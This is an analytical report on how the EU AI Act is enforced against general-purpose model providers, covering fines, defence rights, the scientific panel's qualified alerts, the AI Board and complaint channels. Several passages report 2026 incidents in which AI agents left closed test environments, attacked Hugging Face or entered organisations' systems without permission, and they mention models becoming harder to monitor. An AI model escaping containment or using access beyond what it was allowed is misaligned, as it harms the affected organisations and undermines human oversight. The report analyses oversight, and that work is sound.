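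The maximum fine of 7% of turnover given in some press reports on the AI Act applies to the practices that the Act bans outright. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives this figure, along with an alternative maximum of €35 million, for the ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 7% would be €1.4 billion, more than twice the limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The same article describes requests for information that the Commission sent to Apple, Google and Meta on 2 December 2026. The Commission made those requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not Article 91 of the AI Act.

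A second error, more important here, is Lawfare's claim that providers face a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. Under Article 101, the maximum is the same as for other breaches. The 1% figure comes from Article 99 and, as Mondaq explains, applies to companies that give false information about AI systems to national authorities or to the bodies that certify those systems. A lower maximum for withholding information could let a company with something serious to hide save money by refusing to answer.

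The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can then impose a fine for any of these:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act
- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission considers how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when setting the fine, along with the provider's commitments, including those in the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

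The Act is less clear about what happens if a provider keeps refusing. Competition authorities often charge a daily sum until a company complies. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty" payments in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence empowering the Commission mentions only fines, and the implementing regulation sets no daily rate. Unless the courts interpret the power broadly, the Commission may have to impose repeated fines instead.

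### The provider's defence

The Commission can request information, test a model and ask for measures before it opens formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and from then on the provider has more rights.

The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow it to respond. The European Commission regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to do so and limits the response to 50 pages, excluding annexes that only supply evidence. Fifty pages is short for a dispute about how a large model behaves, so much of the technical argument will probably end up in the annexes.

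The provider can see the Commission's file only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings. It then receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts acting for the provider may read nearly everything else in full, but they can't show it to the provider. They can't be its employees, and they must tell the Commission if they join it or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation. Even they can't see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel. If an alert from the panel leads to an investigation, the provider could therefore be fined without ever reading the panel's internal discussion of its model.

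The Commission benefits from not opening its file to companies at the start. A company that receives a request for information doesn't know what the office already has, and it has to answer fully or risk a fine for misleading the office. A company that has to hand over its weights is in the same position. Companies may find this unfair, but a provider that had already seen the file could much more easily fit its answers to the evidence.

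The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a company broke a rule on a single day in September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031 to fine it. A request for information in June 2030 would extend that to June 2035, and further steps could extend it to September 2036, or later if the case went to court in between. Ten years is useful for harms that take years to become visible, but it may still be too short for changes that happen over a generation.

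### July and August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers after two incidents. In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes both incidents.

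The companies had told the Commission before they told the public. An official told reporters that the companies would supply more information and that the Commission would then consider a more formal follow-up, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official spoke on 31 July, two days before the Commission could compel answers.

The requests went out in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and the 29th according to Mondaq. The later date can't be right for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU, is also closer to the companies that received the requests. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama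 mentions that Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain Mondaq's date.

Accounts also differ on which companies the figure of "more than 30" covers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security or training. Boursorama reports the same total from the Commission's statement of 1 September, but for questions about copyright and about the safety and security of models. Mondaq applies the figure only to the copyright questions, and describes the recipients as companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

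The spokesman's version is more reliable, since it comes from the Commission and two outlets reported it separately. But the difference may be small. Only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler, and far fewer companies make such models. If nearly all the recipients got questions about copyright and only a handful got questions about safety, "more than 30" would be roughly right for both versions. Quoting the figure as the number of companies under investigation for dangerous models probably overstates that number several times over.

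The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor their models after release. Virkkunen later described outside testing as a duty under the Act. That goes further than Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't say outsiders must do it. The Code of Practice contains a firmer commitment to independent evaluation, so a company that hasn't signed it could answer that its own tests were adequate.

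Of the three subjects, monitoring is the most closely related to the gradual loss of human influence, but the office was more likely looking for misuse and break-ins. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying in October that the current risks are mainly in cybersecurity. Her concerns for the future include biological weapons and terrorism.

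### The questions of 6 November

The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. In October cash.ch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews account that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. She had not been able to verify this independently. If it is correct, the office moved to a formal demand after cooperation had produced too little, as Article 91 envisages.

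All the companies answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* dates these to Friday 6 November. The scientific panel had held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, and it contributed some of the questions, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had got out of a closed test environment, which models were involved, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

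Virkkunen explained the second round to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon a few days later. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the reports didn't give a complete account. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

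Her admission exposes a weakness in monitoring by request, which is that the office has to know roughly what to ask about. In these cases it had a named victim, approximate dates, and two companies that had come forward, yet it still needed a second round of questions to find out how often the same thing had happened. When a council's clerks are slowly replaced, the office has no such starting point. The AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers, which could help where someone inside a company has noticed a pattern, but a clerk who sees the same pattern at the council has much less to tell an office that supervises model providers.

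In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that requests for information are the usual first step and that investigations could follow. Euronews described the Commission as already investigating both companies, but Virkkunen's account fits the procedure better, since the Commission can use its powers to gather information without opening a formal case.

Uuk reports on an open letter to EU leaders that calls on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter comes from three organisations that work on AI policy, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and has support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. It also argues that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those declarations, for example on training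 compute and test results. Requests for information have the same limit, since the Commission can punish a false answer only after discovering that it is false.

### Does the Act cover testing?

The incidents may also determine how far the AI Office's authority reaches. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because the models were being tested when they broke out. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. If the exemption covers these cases, the provider of an unreleased model could damage another company's systems without breaching the Act's rules on models. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, would still apply.

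The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned, temporary trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. Although the attack on another company's servers happened in the real world, it doesn't fit this description well, because the agent left a closed environment on its own initiative.

The duties give the Commission a better argument. The duty to notify it of a large model and the Code's requirement of a full risk assessment can both apply before release, which would make little sense if the Commission had no authority over anything that happened before then. Where a company already sells a model in the EU, the office can ask what an incident in testing revealed about that model, even if the incident itself falls under the exemption.

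This argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell. If the company used the model only for its own research, the Commission would have to show that its questions concerned the company's duties for some other model. If the company refused to answer on this ground, the Commission could fine it, and the Court of Justice would probably have to decide how far the exemption goes.

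## How the scientific panel raises a qualified alert

The AI Office first questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that the companies or journalists had already disclosed. The scientific panel can warn the office without waiting for such disclosures. If a majority of its 60 members suspect that a model is dangerous, or that it qualifies as a model with systemic risk, they can send the office a qualified alert. The office must then decide whether to use its powers over the provider. Article 90 of the AI Act lists the grounds for an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure, who may join the panel and who pays its members.

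### The members and their fields

Besides raising alerts, panel members have duties under Article 68 to help develop tests for models, advise on which models pose systemic risk, and support national authorities that ask for help, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and named the members almost a year later.

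The regulation limits the panel to 60 members. Its recitals describe the limit as a compromise between having a wide range of expertise and keeping the panel functional. Members sit as individuals and can't send a colleague in their place. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority, and the Commission appoints them. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, a Belgian.

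The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked candidates for expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
- methods for assessing risk
- technical safeguards
- misuse of models and risks from their deployment
- cyber offence
- the security of AI companies themselves
- dangers that emerge from a model's own tendencies, such as deception
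- measuring the compute used in training

None of these is about public administration or political institutions. A researcher who studies how ministries come to depend on software could still have applied, because the call counts economic impact analysis and fundamental rights assessments as forms of evaluation and includes "risks to society" under misuse and deployment.

At least one panel member has described a problem very similar to that of the parking council, which stopped checking its AI system's output when it let its clerks retire. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how information and disinformation spread online, told the Italian news site Key4biz that the effort needed to check an AI system's output becomes crucial whenever people delegate a task to it. He wants to know how that effort varies between uses.

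Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist on the EU panel, also co-chairs the United Nations' similarly named Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September 2026 the UN panel published its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. The panel warned that safeguards designed today may fail once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Members of the EU panel could attach the brief to an alert as evidence, though it doesn't itself start any procedure under the AI Act.

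### National quotas and the published list

The regulation calls for between one and three panel members from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the other members of the European Economic Area. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members. According to the recitals, the quotas are meant to ensure fair geographical representation, and they leave room for other nationalities because the Commission also wanted perspectives from outside Europe. The Commission may leave a country without a member if nobody suitable applies, or if filling the seat would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

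Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, objected to the quotas before the Commission had made its choice. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the member states insisted on them because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models. He thought too many earlier expert groups had consisted of generalists who were close to government but had little connection to the technology. He wanted people who had tested such models from outside the companies, and more members in their twenties and thirties. He urged the Commission to use its exception.

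The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities, so it is possible to see how much the quotas restricted the choice.

| Nationality | Members from each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 2 | 12 |
| The other 14 EU countries | 1 | 14 |
| Iceland, Norway | 1 | 2 |
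| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 2 | 6 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 1 | 5 |

The quotas clearly affected who was chosen. Forty-nine members count towards the minimum of 48, so the Commission used 11 of the 12 seats open to other nationalities. (Zenner also counted Swiss nationals towards the 48, but Switzerland isn't in the European Economic Area.) Seven countries have reached their maximum, so the Commission couldn't have added a fourth German or Swede. Every EU country has a member, but Liechtenstein has none. This may be because nobody suitable applied or because the Commission used its exception.

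The nationality rule matters less than Zenner feared, though, because it doesn't concern where people work. Key4biz reports that of the three Italians, only Quattrociocchi works in Italy; the others are at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Cambridge counts five panel members, including the chair, as current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The five are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so they all fill European seats, and the Commission could meet its quotas while recruiting from a leading British research centre.

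Some members also fit Zenner's description of an outside tester. Marius Hobbhahn, a German, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' models for deceptive behaviour. But the Commission describes most members as academics, so probably only a minority test the newest models for a living. Zenner's doubt about the countries with a single seat can't be resolved from the list of members, because it doesn't show who else applied.

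### Independence from AI companies

During their term, panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The call for applications went further and ruled out any contract with a provider, which, read literally, would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription.

Former employees of AI companies can join the panel. Candidates had to declare jobs, consultancy work and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments. They had to give details of any such interests, but these didn't automatically exclude them. The Commission must publish the declarations, which according to the recitals is meant to create trust in the panel's work. Zenner argued that many of the best researchers have had grants or testing contracts from industry, and that this is acceptable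 as long as enough other members have no such ties.

His argument is reasonable for a body that decides by majority. It is weaker for the few members who prepare an alert, since they choose the evidence that the others see. When the Commission assigns members to a task, it must therefore consider possible conflicts of interest. The regulation has no such check when members start work on an alert on their own initiative.

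### From suspicion to evidence

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions of Article 51, which means that it belongs in the class with systemic risk

The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion, not proof, to raise a qualified alert. An alert about a concrete risk can concern any general-purpose model, including one far below the compute threshold, though a sudden danger fits the word "concrete" more easily than a slow one. An alert based on Article 51 needs no sign of harm. A model's performance could be enough if it matched that of the leading models and the company had never notified the Commission about the model.

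Suppose a panel member tests a popular model at her university and finds that it will plan attacks on hospital networks despite its safeguards. To raise a qualified alert, she needs more support from her colleagues as the procedure goes on.

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | No minimum | Nobody |
| Ask for a hearing | 3 | The chair and the secretariat |
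| Ask for a provider's data | 20 | The AI Office |
| Adopt an alert | 31 | Nobody |

The Commission normally assigns the scientific panel's tasks, in consultation with the chair, and may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work. But the regulation allows members to prepare an alert "on their own initiative" at any time. This is the panel's most important freedom, because the AI Office can't keep a subject off the panel's agenda by never asking about it.

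If she wants to hear from people outside the panel, she needs two colleagues to join her in asking for a hearing. The chair may then ask the secretariat, the Commission staff who support the panel, to organise one. In the hospital case, she could invite the people who run hospital networks. A hearing could be even more useful in the parking council case, because Article 91 doesn't cover the council or its software firm. The panel could invite both, along with the clerks, though any of them could decline.

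The Commission must publish the participants and conclusions of a hearing. This helps public trust, but a company named in a warning could learn of the panel's suspicion before the AI Office had decided what to do. Hearings therefore suit broad questions, such as how public bodies use AI, better than flaws that attackers could exploit.

### Asking for a provider's data

To get documents from a company, the panel has to ask the Commission to demand them under Article 91 of the AI Act and to share the answer. Only a rapporteur can make this request, and at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the work would be impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs, which can be hard when nobody on the panel has seen the documents.

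A member who starts an alert on her own initiative must first be appointed rapporteur, and without that appointment, twenty supporters may be of no use to her. One article of the regulation gives the appointment to the Commission and another gives it to the secretariat. The AI Office is part of the Commission and helps run the secretariat, so it has a say either way.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals, this check is needed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It also makes practical sense, because the Commission issues the demand in its own name and would have to defend it in court. If the office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions, so the member states would notice if it refused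 habitually.

After a company answers, the office can still withhold the information from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. Otherwise the rapporteur and contributors, usually three people, get access for a limited time. They must first describe how they will protect the information and promise to use it only for the stated purpose.

Letting only three members read a company's documents protects the company well, but it leaves the other 57 voting on evidence they can't read. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from members who haven't seen the documents. The regulation doesn't specify how much the three readers may tell the others. If they can describe the evidence only in general terms, their colleagues will have to take their word for it, and some will understandably refuse to accuse a company on that basis.

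The hospital alert could avoid these difficulties because the evidence is the model's answers, which any member could reproduce. A member worried about the loss of human influence would rely much more on the company for evidence. She would want to know how many public bodies use a model, for which decisions, and how that use had changed over several years. The panel would have to ask the AI Office for this evidence of a slow harm, and the office could refuse.

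The whole process would last 11 weeks if the office used its full two weeks, the company had four weeks to answer, the panel needed three weeks to read and vote, and the office took another two weeks over the alert. Only the two-week limits are fixed. If the office asks the rapporteur for more detail, its two weeks don't begin until it receives the answer.

### The vote

An alert needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members", according to the European Commission's regulation. With 60 members, the panel needs 31 votes. The recitals explain that a majority is required because an alert can have serious consequences for the provider.

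An alert needs a majority of all panel members, so abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. If 45 members took part, 69% of them would have to support the alert, rising to 78% if only 40 did. Many members will have no special knowledge of the danger, because the Commission chose the panel to cover eight fields. An expert on measuring compute may well prefer to abstain on an alert about hospital networks.

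The panel's rules of procedure could make alerts much easier to adopt. They must contain voting rules, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel adopted alerts that way, members who didn't reply would count in favour. This would fit poorly with the reason for requiring a majority, and a provider could object that 31 members had never supported the accusation against it.

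The regulation doesn't provide for a minority alert. If 30 members were convinced and 30 weren't, the panel couldn't send an alert under Article 90. The convinced members could still publish their own research or speak to the AI Office informally, provided they respected confidentiality, but the office would have no duty to answer them within two weeks.

### Delivery and the two-week answer

An alert must contain at least the provider's point of contact, the facts and reasons behind the alert, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what members have found out for themselves. If the AI Office has refused a request for data, the panel could mention the refusal there.

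Article 90 describes the contact given in an alert as that of a provider whose model poses systemic risk. This wording fits badly with alerts about models that the Commission hasn't yet classified, but it probably doesn't prevent them. If it did, the panel could never use an alert to point out a model that should have been classified but wasn't.

The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The interface must also let users withdraw, correct, modify and close alerts. The regulation requires a majority to issue an alert but doesn't mention one for withdrawal, so the panel would be wise to set a rule for this in its rules of procedure. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether a few members, under pressure from a provider, could withdraw an alert that 31 had adopted.

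The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for measures. It must inform the AI Board before using any of these powers. It can also ask the panel to add to the alert, and the two weeks then start once the panel has done so. An alert can also lead to designation under Article 52, as artificialintelligenceact.eu points out, but the regulation's rules on handling alerts don't mention this.

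If the office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate the model and thinks this would make her less impartial in a task she already has, it must give that task to someone else. The member who found the hospital problem might therefore have to choose between testing the model for the Commission and advising it on the case.

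If the office doesn't act, it closes the alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so 31 experts can make the office consider a danger but can't make it investigate. The regulation also doesn't require the office to tell the panel why it closed the alert. This looks like a gap, because the same regulation requires reasons when the office refuses the panel's request for data or turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. An alert is more serious than either request, and the panel would struggle to write a better one without knowing why the last one failed.

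After a refusal, nothing in the regulation prevents the panel from adopting a second alert with better evidence. Its members include well-known researchers whom the office would be reluctant to ignore twice, but this pressure works best when the public knows about the alert.

### How much the panel depends on the AI Office

The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat identifies conflicts of interest, handles requests for the panel's help and checks that members follow the rules of procedure. The recitals give efficiency as the reason for this arrangement. The panel's sixty members have jobs elsewhere, so they need permanent staff, and staff from the AI Office know the files. But those staff also work for the office that will judge the panel's alerts, so the office may know about a draft alert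 long before the panel votes on it. The Joint Research Centre's involvement reduces this problem a little, although the centre is also part of the Commission.

The panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them. A majority of members must also vote for them, so each side can block the other. For alerts, the rules may add "more specific procedures" to the majority requirement. Requiring a working group to review every draft, for example, could improve the quality of alerts or delay them for months. Members who wanted a faster procedure would need the secretariat's consent.

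Under Article 9 of the regulation, rapporteurs and contributors are paid for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The recitals state that members deserve to be paid for supporting enforcement, but they too refer only to work done at the office's request. If the office asked three members to study how models help attackers, they would be paid. If the same three prepared an alert about hospital networks on their own initiative, they could recover travel costs for meetings but would not be paid for the work.

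This probably makes little difference to a short alert based on tests a member has already run. An alert about slow changes in how governments use AI could take months of reading, interviews and argument with colleagues, which members would have to fit around their other work. The panel may be free to choose any subject, but it will more easily finish alerts that the AI Office also wants. The simplest remedy would be to pay rapporteurs for any alert that reaches a vote, whoever began it, though the Commission would have to amend its own regulation to do so.

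The Commission also appoints members, renews their terms, and can dismiss them if they lose their independence from AI companies or break confidentiality. The call for applications adds that it can dismiss a member who is no longer "capable of contributing effectively" to the group. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and there is no sign that the Commission has tried to give any. Still, the rules protecting members from pressure by AI companies are much more detailed than those protecting them from pressure by the Commission.

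### Whether the public would hear of an alert

The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or strategic interests of the EU. The regulation doesn't list alerts there, but they may still be covered, because alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68 and an alert could count as an opinion given in carrying out that task.

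The call for applications suggests the opposite. Its rules on preparing documents list "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, but its duty to publish covers only opinions and recommendations. The omission could be an oversight, since the regulation's article on publication also contains a mistake, citing the wrong paragraph for hearings. But there is an obvious reason to keep some alerts secret. If the hospital alert were published before the company had repaired its model, attackers would learn which model to use.

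A reasonable solution would be to publish each alert, without its confidential parts, once the danger had passed or the AI Office had closed the case. The call gives some support for this, since it describes openness as the general rule and allows exceptions only where disclosure would harm an interest protected by the EU's law on access to documents. That law also lets members of the public request unpublished Commission documents, but they would first need some reason to think an alert existed.

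Secrecy has a different effect when the danger is slow. An alert that ministries are losing their ability to check AI systems would contain little that an attacker could use, and much of its value would come from informing parliaments and the public. If the AI Office could close such an alert secretly and without giving reasons, the warning would not reach those best placed to respond.

### The panel's first months

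The Commission had hoped for alerts much earlier. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before it could use its full powers. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until ten months into that year, two months before it could use those powers.

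The panel had to deal with an emergency almost immediately after it was set up. Virkkunen attended its special meeting of 9 October 2026 on the loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission, the agenda also covered monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors).

In its account of how the panel contributed to the November questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission mentions no alert and no formal request by 20 members. The panel seems to have influenced an investigation simply by meeting the people running it. Such meetings may remain the usual route for urgent matters that already worry the AI Office, since they are quicker than an alert and need no majority. An alert is more useful when the office isn't worried, because it obliges the office to at least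 consider the matter.

The panel met again on 23 November, in Brussels and online. This was its second regular meeting and the first that members could attend in person. In the morning, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and explained where it needed scientific advice. It also invited members to suggest topics for future work, which they would then discuss with the office. The European Commission lists five subjects for the afternoon:

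- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The gradual loss of human influence would fit best under socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use a technology. It could also come under loss of control, but after the summer's incidents members will probably take that term to mean agents escaping from test environments. The Commission doesn't mention gradual loss of influence in its account of the meeting. But the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work, so members who cared about the subject had a good opportunity to propose it.

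By late November 2026, nearly six months after the panel's appointment, the Commission had announced no qualified alert. Its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, listed no opinions or recommendations. It also had no rules of procedure, although the regulation requires the secretariat to publish them without undue delay. Most likely, the panel had not yet sent an alert, since it had held only two regular meetings and had spent much of the autumn on incidents that the AI Office was already investigating. But it is unclear whether the Commission has to publish alerts, so the panel may have sent one that was not announced.

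## What the AI Board, national authorities and other companies can contribute

If the scientific panel sends an alert, the AI Office has to inform the AI Board before it uses its powers over the provider. The Board can comment but can't stop the Office. National authorities, companies that build products on a model, and, within limits, the public can also bring problems to the Office. Some of them know things that a model provider may not, such as how a town council uses its chatbot.

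### Who sits on the AI Board

Each of the 27 member states appoints one representative to the AI Board for a three-year term, renewable once. Under Article 65, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, representatives must have enough authority at home to contribute to the Board's work and to coordinate their country's AI authorities, including by collecting information from them. In principle, a representative could ask these authorities how many councils let software decide which appeals a clerk reads.

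The AI Office attends the AI Board's meetings without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are also observers, according to the European Commission's page on the Board. The Board can invite other authorities and experts when a subject concerns them.

Article 65 requires the AI Board to have two permanent sub-groups. One is for market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems follow the rules, and the other is for notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Board can add other sub-groups, and it has a steering group on general-purpose models.

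The Board's job is to "advise and assist" the Commission and the member states. Its tasks, listed in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board*, include advice on enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Recital 149, on Hannes Snellman's website, describes these tasks as advisory and mentions opinions, recommendations and contributions to guidance. The Commission can disregard any of these.

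### When the AI Office must inform the Board

The Act involves the Board in enforcement against model providers in three ways:

- After a qualified alert, the Commission must inform the Board before using its powers to assess the matter.
- The AI Office must inform the Board of any measure under Articles 91 to 94, such as a request for information or a request to withdraw a model.
- Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the Board.

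The first two duties come from Article 90. The words "any measure" suggest that the second duty covers all measures, but a provider or a cautious official might argue that it covers only those that follow an alert, because the article is about alerts.

Only the duty to consult gives the Board a chance to state its view before the Commission acts, and the Commission needn't follow that view. After an alert, the Commission must inform the Board of its plans and then "may exercise" its powers. The Commission's regulation on the scientific panel repeats this duty to inform and adds no waiting period. The office could therefore comply by emailing the Board in the morning and sending a company its questions that afternoon.

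The Board can still give the Commission an opinion on an alert, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66* shows. Member states can also send the Board their own opinions on alerts, so a government that disagrees with the others can record its view. Article 66 sets no deadline for any of these opinions.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about an alert, and the Board will rarely have a meeting scheduled in that time. The Board first met on 10 September 2024, according to the European Commission, and held its seventh meeting on 20 March 2026, so its meetings have been about three months apart on average. Unless it holds an extra meeting or responds in writing, its opinion will usually arrive after the Office has decided.

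When the office closes an alert without acting, neither Article 90 nor the regulation expressly requires it to tell the Board. The office should probably share every alert, because the Board cannot give an opinion on one it does not know about, but a clear rule would be better. The panel may receive no reasons for a refusal, and the 27 governments on the Board would be well placed to ask for them.

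### Requests from national authorities

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. A national authority that needs the Commission's powers for its own work can ask the Commission to use them. For example, an authority investigating a chatbot that manipulates people might need to know how the provider tested the underlying model.

The AI Omnibus created a more detailed procedure for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75, a national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach can ask the office to assess it. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it thinks the company has broken. The office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. If it acts, it must keep the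 authority informed of major developments.

Article 75a also lets an authority send a request when it only has "reason to suspect" a breach, but the sentence allowing this contains no deadline and no duty to give reasons. An authority with good evidence should therefore use the first procedure.

National authorities can also ask the scientific panel for help with their own investigations. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, considering how busy the panel is and whether all member states have fair access to it. If the office agrees, the Commission appoints three panel members to the task. Simultaneous requests from all 27 countries would require 81 appointments, so some of the panel's 60 members would have to take on more than one task. A country may have to pay the experts at the same rate as the Commission.

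The national market surveillance authority must in turn assist the AI Office if an investigation of an AI system involves the data or software of a public authority, such as a ministry or council. This gives the office help from someone who knows how that body works. But the market surveillance authority belongs to the same state as that body, so its help is worth most where it is independent of the government.

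For the gradual loss of human influence, national authorities' most useful contribution is their knowledge of deployers. They supervise organisations like the parking council, and the AI Office mostly doesn't. Article 66 allows the Board to receive member states' views on their experience of monitoring AI systems, particularly systems that contain general-purpose models. If one authority noticed that a few councils could no longer check their software, the Board could find out whether the same was happening in 20 countries.

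So far this is only a possibility. The authorities look for breaches of the Act, and a clerk's retirement doesn't breach it. Some authorities were also set up late, which the recitals of the Omnibus give as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Representatives at a March 2025 meeting mentioned limited resources and difficulty finding technical experts, according to the minutes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025).

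### Complaints by companies that build on a model

Unlike the council, the software firm that built the parking chatbot has the right to complain to the AI Office that a model provider has broken the Act. Article 89, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, gives this right to downstream providers, who must set out the facts and identify the relevant rules.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened this route in practice on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The firm emails a signed form, in any official EU language, explaining why it counts as a downstream provider. It can complain about a breach of any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The simplest complaint would be that a provider hadn't supplied the technical information the firm needed to build its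 product.

Complaints can't be anonymous, so a small firm would have to put its name to a complaint against the supplier its product depends on. This will probably discourage many firms. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused company can get access to the file when it defends itself. The Commission also keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it.

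Even a brave firm has little reason to complain about a loss of human influence, because it earns more as the council hands more work to the chatbot. It could argue that the model provider had neglected the risks from how customers use its model, but that would draw attention to the effects of the firm's own product.

### What deployers and citizens can do

The council, its residents, researchers and campaign groups have no formal way to complain that a model provider has broken its duties. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The tool expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

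The routes differ in what a complaint can cover and in what the AI Office owes in return.

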